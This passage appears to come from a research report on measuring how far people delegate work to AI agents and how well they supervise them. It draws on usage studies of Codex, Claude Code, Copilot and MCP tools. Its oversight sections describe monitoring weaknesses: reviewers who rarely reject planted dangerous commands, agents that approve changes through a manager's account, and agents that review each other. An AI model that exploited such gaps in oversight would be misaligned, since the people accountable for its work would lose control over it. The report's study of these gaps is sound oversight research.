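OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage for themselves. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

These gaps are serious for a study of delegation. Suppose the retailer's service team drafts replies in an enterprise account, its programmers give whole jobs to Codex, and its refund agent runs through the API. Signals counts none of this, though it might count a personal question the service manager asks ChatGPT at home. Employers can also connect an AI system to customer records and payment tools, whereas someone chatting in a personal account often still has to copy the answer and act on it. The systems with the most power to act are therefore likely to be among those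 left out.

The exclusion can also make an increase in delegation look like a decline in use. Help with programming, maths and data analysis fell by two-thirds in the consumer series, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Anthropic saw coding move out of its chat product in a similar way.

Message counts may miss some delegation even on personal plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe a feature from August 2026 that lets Plus and Pro users set up a task to run whenever a new email arrives, such as drafting the next steps each time a client sends feedback. Rijo describes the unit in Signals as a single prompt that someone types, so one instruction that sets off 300 runs may count once. ChatGPT pauses for the user's approval before some actions, but message counts would not show how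 often people refuse.

### Enterprise accounts and Codex

OpenAI publishes separate studies of the missing products. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy and administer for their staff. They measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers at the start, it grew roughly fourfold, which suggests that greater use by existing customers accounted for much of the growth.

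Their classifier sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations by task. In a given week, more than half of active users worked on documents or technical writing, and nearly half did technical work such as coding. The study doesn't divide these messages into asking and doing, so it gives no delegated share to compare with the consumer figures. Early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while executives send fewer. Message counts therefore give more weight to a trainee's many drafts than to a director's single question, even if that question is about a major decision such as closing a warehouse.

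*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex, is more informative about delegation. It compares three groups over the 28 days ending 11 June 2026.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| People with individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
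| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues found that people mostly ask Codex to carry out work, such as fixing a program or drafting a document, and consult it much less often. If so, the consumer series leaves out most of the work that organisations delegate to AI. OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to the typical firm, since they have unlimited use and know the product unusually well, but their use may show how other firms will use it later.

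Token shares exaggerate how many people have changed the way they work. Among engineers with organisational accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's, because a minority of heavy users produced most of the text. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. Agents also write more per job, so Codex's share reflects the length of its output as well as how often people use it, as OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) acknowledges. Token counts also don't measure how much a task affects people. An agent might write 50,000 tokens while testing a website and 20 while refusing a refund, even though the refund matters more to the customer.

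The figures also go out of date quickly. Chatterji and colleagues found that chat and similar tools still produced the overwhelming majority of enterprise output up to March 2026. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex accounted for 64% by June. Weekly Codex users in legal departments had grown 108-fold since February, though probably largely because there were very few to begin with.

OpenAI also reports a widening gap between "frontier" firms and typical ones. In June, the top 10% of its enterprise customers produced 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as firms in the middle, up from 2.6 times in January. An average across all firms would hide this gap. OpenAI's earlier *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* gave a ratio of 3.5, but it defined the frontier as the 95th percentile, so that figure isn't comparable with the other two.

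Users are also giving Codex larger jobs. A classifier estimated how long each request in a small sample of individual accounts would take an experienced person. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Part of this rise could come from users sending more requests, since each one is another chance to cross the threshold. Still, a twelvefold increase suggests that many users now hand over jobs they would once have split up or done themselves. The data don't show how carefully they check the results.

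The boundary between chat and agent products is also less sharp than one might expect from their names. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an outside tool. A dataset that excludes Codex therefore misses a lot of delegation but still includes some tool use.

### Microsoft and Perplexity

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook and can draw on an employer's files, emails and meeting transcripts. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed its chat function and estimated that 82–89% of use was for work. They used most of their roughly 5.5 million sessions to track trends during the summer of 2025. Their main results on what users want come from 175,274 prompts in one week of February 2026. Almost 60% of these were requests for information or to refine existing text.

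Most usefully, the study uses a classifier to identify the work activities in each conversation's "user goal" separately from those in its "Copilot action". If an employee asks how to calm an angry customer, the goal is to resolve a complaint, and Copilot's action is to give advice. If the employee instead asks Copilot to write the reply, Copilot does part of the work of resolving the complaint. This distinction reveals more about delegation than a list of topics would, because it helps show whether the person keeps the task or hands it to Copilot.

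Counts and colleagues found an average of 1.68 activities in the user's goals and 3.26 in Copilot's actions. A long answer gives the classifier more to match than a short request, so the difference does not mean that Copilot did twice as much work. The activities most skewed towards Copilot's actions were advice, information and help with paperwork. Counts and colleagues describe Copilot's role as mainly assistive. Their data exclude what Copilot does directly inside a document or inbox, such as summarising an email thread.

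The method comes from an earlier Microsoft study (Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) of 200,000 Copilot conversations. Microsoft's separate diffusion reports cover adoption, estimating the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, has studied how people use its agents. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary of this work, a 2025 study found that people used Perplexity's browser agent for shopping, travel, learning and career tasks as well as office work. A 2026 study compared similar tasks on Perplexity's search product and on Computer, its more autonomous agent. Computer did much more of the work, finished sooner and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. This is useful evidence that product design affects how much people delegate. The wider range also means that some of what people hand to an agent is work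 they would not otherwise have done, so delegating it does not take away control they had before.

### The same request under different labels

The schemes differ in what they count as well as in their categories.

| Scheme | What receives a label | Labels | What they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Signals | One message | Asking, doing, expressing | What the user wants |
| Anthropic Economic Index | A whole chat, or one API request with its answer | Five styles, grouped into automation and augmentation | How the user and Claude share the work |
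| Microsoft 365 Copilot | One prompt for intent, a whole conversation for work activities | Intents, plus O\*NET activities for each side | What the user wants and what Copilot does |

If an employee pastes in a complaint and types "write a reply to this customer", OpenAI classifies the message as "doing" and its topic as writing. Anthropic's label depends on the rest of the conversation.

| What happens | OpenAI's consumer data | Anthropic's data |
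|---|---|---|
| The employee takes the first draft | 1 doing message | 1 automated chat (directive) |
| The employee asks for a warmer tone, then for a shorter version | 3 doing messages | Probably 1 augmented chat (task iteration) |
| The employee writes the reply and asks whether it is clear | Probably 1 asking message | 1 augmented chat (validation) |
| The retailer's software sends the request by itself | Not covered | 1 API record, probably automated |

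Suppose that ten employees take the first draft and ten others ask for two revisions each. Under OpenAI's scheme, all 40 messages count as "doing", or 100%. Under Anthropic's, ten of the 20 chats count as automated, or 50%. Both figures describe the same behavior, so the gap comes entirely from the labels and from counting messages in one case and chats in the other.

It would therefore be a mistake to compare the 40% of ChatGPT messages that were doing with Anthropic's automation share and conclude that Claude's users delegate more. Adding the two numbers, or averaging them, would be worse. An estimate for the whole market would need one definition of a delegated task, the share of each provider's tasks that meet it (*d*), and each provider's share of all tasks (*s*):

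market share of delegation = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ

"Doing" and "automation" measure different things, so they cannot both be used to estimate *d*. The number of messages cannot be used for *s*, because one task may take a single message or thirty. An employee who drafts a reply in ChatGPT and checks it in Claude would also be counted twice unless somebody could link the two records.

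Researchers could at least measure how far the labels overlap by running OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifier instructions on the same conversations. This would show how often a chat made up of messages OpenAI labels "doing" is also one Anthropic labels "automation". OpenAI has published its instructions in full, and the conversations could come from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Microsoft used to develop its own categories. The results would apply only to ordinary chats. For companies' agents, the providers would have to run the comparison on their own private records.

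## Records of AI agents acting with little supervision

Counting messages works reasonably well for chat, which consists mostly of messages, but an agent does most of its work between messages. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. A count of prompts alone would not distinguish such a session from a short chat.

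Researchers who study agents count tool calls or measure turns. A turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread. They suggest tracking the size of the tasks people hand over, how long agents run, and how many run at once.

Suppose a programmer at the furniture retailer asks an agent to rebuild the web page where customers request refunds, then goes to lunch. The agent might respond to that single message with a 40-minute turn of 120 tool calls. The length of the turn and the number of tool calls don't show whether the programmer tests the page before customers use it.

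### Anthropic's two sets of records

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, is the most detailed public study of agent supervision. It draws on 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls that customers' agents made through the public API, and on interactive Claude Code sessions.

Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it can link the requests in a session and follow the work from start to finish. It can't do this for the API, because each customer decides how to split a job into requests, and Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job. Its classifier can read the instructions and earlier conversation sent with an API tool call, but it can't reconstruct the whole sequence of actions.

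This matters when small actions add up. If the retailer's agent refunded 300 customers overnight because of a mistaken rule, the API records could show 300 minor, low-risk payments, and nobody could use them to work out the total loss. The Claude Code records would show such a sequence, but they come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software.

### How long agents run

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of users, and because people came back from holiday to more narrowly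 defined tasks.

Two other data sets show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who chose to publicly log their work with coding agents. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's study by jellyfishresearch, used Claude Code records from several companies.

| Source | Whose Claude Code turns | Median | 99.9th percentile |
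|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers who share their sessions | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch | Staff at several companies | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

The vendor's method cannot record a turn shorter than one minute, so its median is probably too high. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters and may not resemble other users. Still, in all three sources, people mostly hand over short pieces of work and a tiny share of turns last around an hour or more, so headlines about the longest turns don't describe typical use.

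A long turn may contain little independent work. In the vendor's sample, one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated testing and release process to finish. Another checked on a job every ten minutes. A faster model also shortens turns without reducing what people delegate, and a more ambitious request lengthens them.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that the longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. It also compares the 99.9th percentile of turn length, by then about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had found that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers measure different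 things. An agent that finished a five-hour job in 20 minutes would count as a 20-minute turn, even if its user had delegated the whole job. Stronger evidence is that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled.

The number of agents a person runs at once may matter more for supervision than the length of each turn. Johnston and colleagues report that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee's Codex agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours a day, which requires several agents running at the same time. If those hours were spread evenly over the day, someone who worked for ten hours would be present for only about 30 of the 71.

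Few people outside OpenAI work this way. In the week before that date, about two-thirds of Codex users with organisational accounts never ran two agents at the same time, compared with 10.7% of users at OpenAI. Nearly 29% of users at OpenAI ran five or more at once at some point. Someone who can follow one agent for 45 minutes is unlikely to read everything that five agents do in ten minutes.

These figures probably omit the least supervised runs. Anthropic's run lengths cover only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues leave out turns that run as part of a batch script. Anthropic's June study of 400,000 sessions also excluded non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. If the retailer's software starts an agent every night to reorder stock, these data sets would probably omit the run because it doesn't begin with a prompt from a person.

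### From approving to monitoring

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains this by a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves every step rarely has to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, the rise in automatic approval does not simply mean that users are losing control.

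However, the two rates are separate averages, so they would look the same if some experienced users approved everything and hardly looked while others watched closely and interrupted often. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and new users may approve each action only because that is the default. The experienced users are also an unusual group, because the approval and interruption data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day.

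Some interruptions have little to do with oversight. Anthropic grouped the reasons and found that users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share also held for experienced users, they would interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of their turns.

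Counting only interruptions misses most of the supervision that people do. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but objected after about 46% by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting a failure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that their oversight also begins before the agent acts, when they configure it and plan the work, and continues as they check the results.

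Anthropic's June study supports the idea that people keep control of the plan. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages weight every decision equally, though. How a refund page checks a customer's identity is an execution decision, and it could matter more than several choices about the page's purpose.

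Agents can also hand control back by asking questions. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found instead that users interrupted more often than agents asked for clarification, which happened in only about 3% of turns. The two studies cover different groups of users and may use different definitions, so it is unclear how much agents in general limit their own autonomy.

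### Whether supervisors catch errors

An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment. To know whether supervision works, one also has to know how many errors there were:

catch rate = errors the supervisor stops ÷ errors the agent makes

Usage logs give at best a rough count of the errors that people noticed, and approval rates don't show how many dangerous requests they caught. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that many click through by reflex. But careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer who rejects all of those and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% of requests, and so does a reviewer who approves every dangerous request and rejects 3% of the safe ones.

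Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval. Even so, the fall during a session fits the idea that repeated requests wear down attention. In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command.

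Closer attention does not guarantee that people find errors either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a programming agent whose work was correct, failed visibly or contained a defect with no obvious sign. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The study is small, but it directly tests the weak point in the monitoring argument, because users who believe the work is fine have no reason to interrupt.

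Baumann and colleagues compared coding sessions from real projects by how much of the final code the agent had written. A scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, 0.15 where people and agents wrote it together, and 0.12 where people wrote it all. Users objected about equally often in all three groups, so visible supervision was similar even though the rates of remaining flaws were very different. The projects may also have differed in other ways.

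Software should be one of the easier fields to supervise. As Anthropic points out, people can run code, test it and compare versions before release, whereas checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The retailer's programmer can test whether the refund page loads and accepts a claim, but an employee would have to read the case to judge whether an agent was right to refuse a particular customer. So evidence that programmers monitor agents well would not show that other workers can.

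The approval series has also become much less informative. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so a later rise in sessions without manual approval would mostly reflect the new default. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as too risky, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users can change the setting, and administrators can lock it for a whole organisation, but for people who keep the default, Anthropic's classifier now largely determines which actions need a person's consent.

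### Whether a person was involved

Anthropic had Claude estimate from each API tool call and its context whether people had any control over the agent. It found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

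The 73% is likely to be too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript may contain a customer's message only because the agent is analysing it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, and gives the same warning about direct oversight for the 80%. If *e* is the share of "human involved" labels that are wrong, then:

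true share with human involvement = 73% × (1 − *e*)

If one label in ten were wrong, the true share would be about 66%, and if one in four were wrong, it would be about 55%. Neither figure counts later review that Anthropic cannot see, so the share of actions that somebody eventually checks could be higher.

Human involvement also fell with task complexity, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic adds that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may assign more of the complex tasks.

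The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is a share of tool calls, and the share of jobs that include an irreversible action can be much higher. Suppose one agent edits files 100 times and another handles a complaint in four calls, the last of which emails the customer. Only one of the 104 calls, or about 1%, is irreversible, but one of the two jobs includes an irreversible action. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API tool calls, and its many small edits lower the percentage.

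Claude also scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most calls scored low on risk. Requests to retrieve patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Anthropic cannot tell whether such trades took place, and believes many of the riskiest actions were security tests. It withholds data on very small groups, as it does in the Economic Index.

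Researchers can also look for human involvement in the records of software projects. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which others can review before the code goes into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review. Of those, AI agents alone reviewed 58%, people and agents together 34%, and people alone 8%. People therefore left a review on about 30% of all agent-written pull requests. Unlike Anthropic's estimate, which is probably too high, this figure could be too low, because people may have read some pull requests without leaving a comment.

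A person's name on an approval may not prove that the person gave it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology start-up where agents acted through employees' accounts, and how this affects approvals that the firm uses as evidence of compliance. If an agent can approve a change from a manager's account, the log shows the manager's name whether or not the manager saw the change.

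### The same work in chat and in Claude Code

In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic examined how much the product affects delegation. It used the Index's autonomy score, which runs from 1 to 5 and is separate from the 10-point scale in the February study. Claude Code conversations scored an average of 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork.

About two-thirds of the gap, or roughly 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code. The rest came from differences in what people produced. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared.

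The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session had a single prompt, even though the underlying requests were similar. A person who sends one prompt can't change the argument or tone along the way, as they could over 13 rounds, so they have to put their wishes into the instructions or correct the finished text.

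A stronger model explains only part of the gap. Claude Code uses Opus, Anthropic's more capable model, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. Among conversations using the smaller Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, and Perplexity's comparison of its search and agent products supports this. But people choose which product to use, and those who open Claude Code may already want to delegate more. Randomly assigning users to one of the products would show how much of the gap the design causes.

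### What agents have the tools to do

A developer's logs cover only its own models. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, goes beyond a single developer's models by examining the tools that people publish for agents. It covers 177,436 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers bundle these tools into small programs called MCP servers, which others can download.

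Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, as measured by downloads. Human experts agreed with the model's sorting in 81% of the cases they checked, so classification errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

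Downloads are a rough measure of use. They count installations, so a tool somebody tries once counts the same as one an agent calls a thousand times a day. Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and the figures omit many tools that run remotely or that companies build for themselves. The figures also skew towards programmers, since software tools make up 90% of downloads.

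An agent with a payment tool might still have to ask permission before every transfer. Stein cites a survey of people who build agents, in which 68% said their agents typically take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. The growth of action tools therefore shows that more agents could act on the world, but not that they do so unsupervised.

The UK AI Security Institute's research summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, reports that the number of MCP servers that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, and those transfers may be irreversible. The institute is working with the Bank of England on this project. Its data can show which payment tools are spreading, but not how much money AI systems spend without supervision, which is what Kulveit and colleagues wanted to know. To measure that, banks and payment companies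 would have to record which transactions an agent started and whether a person approved them.

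## Studies of delegation inside firms

An AI developer's logs don't show what the furniture retailer's employees do after an agent finishes, or whether the retailer has stopped hiring for its service team. A researcher with access to the retailer could link its AI records to staff lists, calendars and output figures, and could ask employees what they check.

Anthropic has studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines employment and AI usage records with measures of output, a staff survey, interviews with 17 employees, internal messaging patterns, calendars and interviewers' notes on job candidates. Anthropic published totals and charts but no raw data, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the results.

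### Six agent hours for every employee hour

By August 2026, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, this count covers only interactive sessions that employees started themselves. It includes the time an agent spends generating text and using tools, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, and adds in the hours of subagents, the extra agents that an agent starts to share out a job. For employees, Wilmers and colleagues simply multiplied the number of staff by 40 hours a week:

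ratio = weekly agent hours ÷ (employees × 40)

A ratio of six therefore means 240 agent hours a week for each employee. If employees really worked 60 hours a week, that ratio would be four. The research organisation's reported ratio was 19. Including agents that run without an employee directing them would raise these figures. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article, reports that directed and undirected agents together were already working more hours than employees in March.

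The ratio is a poor measure of how much authority people have handed over. An agent that splits a job among ten subagents for an hour adds about ten hours to the count, so a change in how the software divides its work could raise the ratio even if employees delegated the same work as before. A faster model would lower the ratio by finishing that work in less time.

### Human attention as the bottleneck

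Agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points out that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost the company very little.

Waiting time is also a poor measure of how people supervise. If an agent works for two minutes and then waits eight, waiting makes up 80% of the session whether the employee spent those eight minutes reading its draft closely or was in a meeting and then approved the draft at a glance.

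Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

reading hours = output tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

Non-technical employees would need about half the working week to read the output. The time varied widely by department. Hochstein cites the report's figures of 12 hours a week in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of the output.

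Nobody needs to read everything agents write, because it includes discarded drafts and intermediate steps, and engineers can test code without reading every line. But checking a contract takes longer than reading it at 250 words a minute. The estimate shows that engineers cannot be reading most of what their agents write, but not how much of the unread text someone should have read.

Employees have responded by doing more of what the report calls "meta-work", such as planning for agents, reviewing them and building dashboards to monitor them. A classifier applied to 2,000 one-line chat summaries put meta-work at 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% the following spring. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but it is a share of sessions, which vary in length and don't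 cover all of employees' work.

Some meta-work also delegates supervision to agents. Hochstein's examples from the report include an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and agents that review each other's output. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and urgent problems in the same tone. A sorting agent might fix this, but it would then choose which problems reach a person.

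### Whether people still decide

If attention is scarce, agents could prepare work and then wait for people to make the decisions, or most output could take effect unread while people review a shrinking share of it. Agent hours and meta-work would rise in either case. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee at Anthropic spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which might reflect more time spent on decisions. But the company also tripled in size over about the same period, and larger companies need more coordination.

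To tell the two apart, a firm would have to record how people reviewed each output that takes effect, such as a merged code change, a signed contract or an email to a customer. It would need to note whether a person opened the output beforehand, how long they spent on it, what they changed, whether they could have stopped it, and how much was at stake. Anthropic could then report the share of high-stakes outputs that somebody reviewed. Planted errors would still be necessary, because people can open a document without reading it properly.

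An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff somewhat supports the first reading. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check or had low stakes, and usually did high-level design themselves. Several said the tasks they delegated changed as models improved. However, respondents may have interpreted "fully delegate" in different ways, and they were describing weaker models than those of 2026.

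A person who reads an agent's output and makes the choice may still have little authority over it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the option that the agent would favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. If every option was equally likely to be the agent's favourite, analysts who ignored its advice would have matched it at most half the time. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since such choices often have more than one reasonable answer. But a review record would have shown an expert making each decision, even though the agent's randomly assigned preference had strongly influenced those decisions.

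### Engineers with and without agents

Wilmers and colleagues also tested whether agents raise output by comparing 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They dated adoption from the first month an engineer ran at least five agent sessions. For each adopter, they measured the change from that engineer's earlier output, then subtracted the change among engineers who hadn't adopted agents in the same months. If an adopter went from 20 code changes a month to 35 while the others went from 20 to 25, the estimated effect would be ten code changes a month.

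Output rose markedly after adoption. The method controls for lasting differences between engineers and for anything that affected everyone in a given month. But the engineers' start dates were not randomly assigned, and someone may start using agents in the same month that a large coding project begins. Output would then have risen anyway, but the estimated effect of the agents would include the whole increase. Giving engineers access on randomly chosen dates would solve this problem.

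To check quality, Wilmers and colleagues compared code that the same person had produced by hand and through an agent, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The agent's code was no more likely to be deleted within 90 days or reversed. This suggests that obvious faults were no more common in the agent's code, but faulty code also survives when nobody notices the faults. The result is weaker evidence of quality in a company where people have stopped reading much of the code.

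### A review record from another company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), who have no stake in selling the AI tools, provide the closest thing to the missing review record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The company supplied records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

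Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute much of the rise to AI, and their preferred estimate is that it multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. They caution that the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

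The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The table scales these percentages to the growth in volume, assuming both cover roughly the same period.

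| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | About 211 |
| With a human reviewer's comment | 39 | About 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | About 99 |

The number of changes that people reviewed more than doubled, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Both readings of scarce attention are therefore partly true at this company. The number of human reviews would by itself suggest that oversight had expanded, so the percentages are needed too, although they can obscure how much more reviewing people were doing.

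About half of all pull requests received a human approval without comment, before and after. As in Claude Code, an approval alone is little evidence of careful reading. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and problems with long-term maintenance.

Less human review can also be a deliberate policy. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers as reviewers, describes a dispute over whether people should stay involved at every step. One firm, StrongDM, instructs its agents that humans must not review code, while others want a person to make the final decision to merge. Under StrongDM's rule, a review record would show no human oversight of individual changes, even though people wrote the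 rule. Their continued influence depends on whether they would notice the rule failing and could still return to human review.

### Reorganised roles at Claude's customers

A month after the study of its own staff, Anthropic published *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude. It distinguishes between automation that management introduces, experiments that employees start, and reorganising work around AI. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

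Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks*, reports that one approach was to move people towards tasks that AI could not yet do. The reason a firm keeps a person in a role matters for human influence. If the retailer has employees hear refund appeals only because its agent handles them badly, it will probably remove those employees when the agent improves. A better agent would not be a reason to remove them if the retailer keeps them because customers should be able to appeal to a person. Researchers can learn such reasons from interviews but not from usage logs.

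Cawley also notes that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. Those workers may use an agent because their manager expects it, so a rise in delegation may reflect the manager's wishes more than their own.

Reorganisation can also give employees a different kind of influence. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes an Anthropic design team that used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 the team began having AI write these texts and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Its members now write less of the text themselves, but they help set the instructions that shape what Claude writes.

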